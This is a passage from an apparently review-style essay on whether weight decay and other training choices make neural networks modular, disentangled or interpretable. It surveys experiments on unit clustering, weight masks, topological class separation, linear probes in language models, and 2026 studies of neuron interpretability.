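The 2021 experiments also tested whether the groups were related to the task. After pruning, MLPs that had memorized 3,000 images of random noise with random labels all had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions. Their average n-cut of 8.75 was close to that of networks trained on images of clothing. Networks that failed to learn a larger set of random images did not form these groups. Groups therefore form when a network fits its data, even if the data have no parts for the groups to match.

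Task structure may still have some influence. Filan and colleagues placed two digits side by side and trained one set of networks to add them modulo 10, a task that should favour processing the two halves separately. They trained another set on images with the same digit in both halves, and those networks had to name the digit. Without pruning, all five adding networks were more clustered than their shuffled versions, compared with two of the five naming networks. This evidence is indirect, because the n-cut doesn't measure whether any group handled just one half. In a different test, mixing two kinds of image in one dataset didn't produce clearer groups than training on either kind alone.

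The initial weights had a much larger effect than the L2 penalty in the digit MLPs. Before training, the experimenters randomly assigned each hidden unit to one of ten groups. They multiplied weights between groups by 0.6 and weights within groups by 4.6, which kept the average weight size the same. After ordinary training, the n-cut was 8.72 instead of 10.02, and pruning lowered it to 5.75, with no loss of accuracy. This initialization worked much less well in CNNs.

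This is a clear case of implicit regularization producing modular connectivity. But the groups existed before training, so a low n-cut after training doesn't show that the network learned the structure of the task. Weight decay could even make this method less effective, because it gradually erases the initial weights.

### Units that behave alike

Connections show only indirectly what units do. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) instead looked for groups of units with similar functions. They trained 270 small MLPs on handwritten digits, with nine strengths of L2 penalty, seven of L1 and 14 rates of dropout, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80 per cent accuracy.

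They used two kinds of similarity measure. "Upstream" measures compare how two units respond to inputs, for example whether their activities rise and fall together. "Downstream" measures compare how two units affect the outputs or the loss. For each measure, they built a table of similarities between all pairs of units in a layer and searched for the grouping with the highest Q.

Lange and colleagues predicted that an L2 penalty would have little effect on Q, because rotating the hidden units doesn't change the sum of squared weights. They also expected L1 to raise Q and dropout to lower it. In their experiments, L2 and L1 both raised Q modestly. Dropout raised it by far the most, mainly on the upstream measures.

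The proof of the tie covers linear networks, and these networks had ReLU units, so the failed prediction about L2 doesn't contradict it. The failure also doesn't show that L2 separated the functions, because Q can rise in this experiment when units become copies of one another. Suppose half of a layer's 64 units carry one signal and the other half carry a second, unrelated signal. The upstream similarities then form two perfect blocks, and Q is 0.5. If all 64 units carried independent signals, the layer would be perfectly disentangled, but every similarity would be zero and there would be no groups to find.

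Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout raised Q by producing near-duplicate units. As dropout increased, the number of groups hardly changed, but units within a group became nearly identical, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off during training. Weight decay may have raised Q similarly, since it tends to align hidden units along a few directions, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

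Dropout also produced groups in Qian and colleagues' task with four separate functions, where the groups matched the inputs. We can't check for such a match in digit recognition, and Lange and colleagues say it isn't obvious that this task has a meaningful modular solution.

Their other main finding is that upstream and downstream measures put units into different groups. For example, two units might respond to the same pen stroke, but one raises the score for 3 and the other the score for 8. Upstream measures would treat them as similar, while downstream measures would not. The mismatch was present before training, and training reduced it only slightly. A regularizer could therefore sharpen one set of groups without sharpening the other, so a single Q isn't enough to tell whether a network has become more modular.

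### Specialized parts that networks rarely reuse

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested function more directly. They trained a network on a full task and froze its weights. Then they picked one part of the task and learned a mask, a set of on-off switches for the individual weights. The training objective for the mask rewarded good performance on that part and penalized every weight left on, so the weights that stayed on were roughly those the part needed.

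In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between. So the network had partly specialized, even though using the same inputs and outputs for both operations encouraged sharing.

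In a second experiment, each network had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. Each learned addition twice, instead of learning it once and reusing the same weights for both pairs of numbers. The two masks hardly overlapped. When the experimenters removed the weights needed for the first sum, a feedforward network scored 20 per cent on that sum and 94 per cent on the second. An LSTM, a recurrent network, scored 2 and 100 per cent.

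Sharing thus depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard because ordinary networks have to use the same kind of weights to move information and to transform it. The network can send c and d through an existing adder only after converting them into exactly the form the adder takes as input.

Networks trained on other tasks also had weights tied to particular cases. On SCAN, a test of following simple commands, networks trained on all the data could handle every combination, but masks trained on only some combinations removed weights that other combinations needed, even though the same rules governed all of them. In image classifiers, some weights served a single class. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against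 blue backgrounds.

These experiments vary the task and the architecture rather than the strength of weight decay, but they are still relevant to it because they show that separation and reuse can conflict. The two adders are about as separate as modules can be, yet neither is reused. A connectivity score would increase with their separation but would not measure the duplicated work. The squared-weight penalty favours sharing when several outputs need the same feature of the same inputs, but this doesn't imply that a network will learn to route different inputs to one adder.

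### Weight decay in 96 image classifiers

The studies by Filan, Lange and Csordás's groups date from 2020 to 2022 and used networks that are small by current standards. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (Majhi, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison of training with and without weight decay. It used 96 ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, trained on ten classes of small photographs. The networks covered every combination of four depths, two widths, weight decay of 0 or 0.0005, and training with or without augmentation (random crops and mirror images of the photographs), with three random seeds per combination.

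Majhi studies "disentanglement", but uses the word to mean the separation of classes, such as cats from dogs, and makes no claim about individual factors such as shape, colour and position. A network can separate classes perfectly even if every hidden unit mixes these factors.

To measure the separation, Majhi takes the hidden activities for 200 images of each class and reduces them to the five directions in which they vary most, so that each image is a point in five dimensions. Majhi then places a ball around every point and, as the radius grows, computes the Euler characteristic of the region where the balls of one class overlap those of another. In two dimensions, this is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. The overlap mass is the sum of the absolute value of the Euler characteristic over all radii.

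This mass depends on the geometry of the whole set of points as well as on the classes, so Majhi also calculates

quotient = overlap mass for the real classes / average overlap mass after shuffling the class labels

A quotient near 1 means the classes overlap as much as random groups of the same images would, and a quotient near 0 means they are well separated.

Majhi then compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting. There were 48 such pairs for weight decay and 45 pairs of classes, which gives 2,160 comparisons at each stage of the network. These are the results for the last stage:

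| Change | Overlap mass fell / rose | Class pairs whose quotient fell / rose | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding weight decay | 1,743 / 12 | 2 / 32 | +3.3 points |
| Adding augmentation | 1,307 / 46 | 44 / 0 | +5.5 points |
| Doubling the width | 297 / 26 | 1 / 0 | +1.4 points |

The table counts only statistically significant changes. Weight decay shrank the overlap more often than any other change, yet the quotient rose by about 0.02 for most pairs of classes. Both can happen if the overlap between shuffled classes shrinks by a larger proportion. For example, if weight decay reduces the overlap from 20 to 11 for the real classes and from 100 to 50 for the shuffled ones, the quotient rises from 0.20 to 0.22.

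So weight decay simplified the arrangement of all the images but did not pull the classes further apart relative to chance. Augmentation did, lowering the average quotient from 0.230 to 0.171. Increasing the depth from 20 to 56 layers did not improve accuracy and left the quotient unchanged or slightly higher.

The simplification also occurred mainly at the end of the network. In the first stage after the initial layer, decay increased the overlap mass in 344 comparisons and reduced it in 40. The experiment used just two levels of decay, too few to locate a peak or a threshold. ResNets normally include batch normalization, so adding decay also affected how fast their weights changed direction during training. No control run matched the effective learning rate.

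Majhi's first attempt to follow class separation through training shows how easily weight decay can distort such measurements. The original score rose and fell with the overall size of the hidden activities. Between epochs 50 and 60, the score changed significantly at the first layer in all 225 tests, but only because weight decay was shrinking the activities. Dividing the score by a length measured on the same points removed the error, and the resulting quotient was flat at that layer over the same epochs.

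Even genuine class separation need not reflect structure in the data. Another ResNet, trained without weight decay, memorized random labels for its photographs. Its last stage separated all 45 pairs of classes, with an average quotient of 0.26, while the earlier stages left them mixed. As with the MLPs that memorized random noise, a network's internal structure can reflect whatever it was trained to predict.

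### Easier readout in language models

A language-model study from the same year appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Han and colleagues, whose work on fine-tuning was covered with the studies of the optimizer, also examined how weight decay changes their models' hidden activity. They trained linear probes, which are classifiers that can use only a weighted sum of the activities, on the activity at the last token of a text. One probe classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another sorted news articles into four topics.

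Probes tended to be more accurate on models trained with more weight decay. This held at every layer and in all five groups of models, which came from two model families. However, slightly more weight decay sometimes gave equal or slightly lower accuracy.

Probe accuracy also correlated strongly with performance after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues suggest that if the useful information is already easy to read out, the model has less to learn during fine-tuning. This would help explain why some of their models with a higher loss before fine-tuning did better afterward.

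Two other effects of decay could contribute. It narrowed the gap between training and validation loss, and it lowered the rank of the attention matrices, though these remained nearly full rank at the usual λ = 0.1. The study doesn't separate the three explanations. Han and colleagues did partly check the role of the learning rate by varying the one used to train the original model, and higher decay still gave better performance after fine-tuning. Because the check measured fine-tuned performance, it is weaker evidence about the probe results.

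### Why the two results are compatible

A linear probe can separate classes that differ in only one direction, while Majhi's quotient depends on how the points lie in all five directions it keeps. Suppose two classes of 200 points each are scattered at random along a line 200 units long. Points in the first class lie on average 0.1 above the line and points in the second 0.1 below it, and heights within each class vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. A probe that uses only the height classifies 84 per cent of the points correctly.

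If training removes the errors in height, the probe classifies every point correctly. But the classes are still only 0.2 apart, which is small compared with the typical distance between neighbours along the line. Balls around points from different classes would overlap almost as much as with random labels, so the quotient would hardly change.

In the ResNets themselves, weight decay appears to have made linear readout easier without increasing relative separation. The last layer of a ResNet classifies images from weighted sums of the hidden activities, so its test accuracy measures linear readout. Weight decay raised that accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, while the quotients of the same networks rose slightly.

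The two studies also differ in other ways. Majhi measured the same classes that the ResNets were trained on, while the language models were trained to predict text and not on the probes' categories. Han and colleagues used AdamW and tried many values of λ, while Majhi used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and tried two values.

Neither measurement can show whether each unit encodes only one factor, because rotating the hidden activations does not change the distances between points or what a probe can read out.

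### Neurons with one main job

The latest claims about ordinary networks concern individual units. Many researchers had come to think that the neurons of language models (the hidden units of their MLP layers) were too mixed to study one by one. Mixing had also been seen in image models, where one well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which features share neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

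Several results from 2026 suggest that this step is less necessary than it seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further, estimating that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in one language model have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and its negative activity, so a neuron could have a different job on each pole and still count as clean.

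In a companion paper also from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In one test on a Qwen model, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons available for each token in a layer, and the loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

Other models were less sparse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for a full account of a single prediction was about 20 times as high.

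Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel.

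That neuron illustrates the difference between upstream and downstream similarity that Lange and colleagues described. It responds to inputs on two unrelated subjects but has a single effect. Much of the older evidence for mixed neurons came from inputs, and much of the newer evidence for clean ones comes from outputs, so both can be accurate for the same network.

A neuron with one main job can still carry information about more than one factor, so it isn't necessarily disentangled. Activity in the "John" neuron doesn't reveal whether the subject is software or scripture. Clean neurons also don't make a network modular. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts. The knowledge is readable, but it isn't in a separate part that an engineer could remove or replace.

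These findings offer little support for weight decay as the cause. Cammarata attributes the mixed neurons of InceptionV1, an early image model, to problems in its architecture and to weak tools for studying it. With later improvements to the architecture but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap switch neurons off or move their outputs to other layers in finished models, which can show what a neuron does but not which part of training made it that way.

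The nonlinear units of an MLP layer at least partly break the tie found in linear networks, which is also a reason to expect meaningful neurons without weight decay. Most large language models are trained with some weight decay, so surveys of existing models can't show whether their neurons would be less clear without it.
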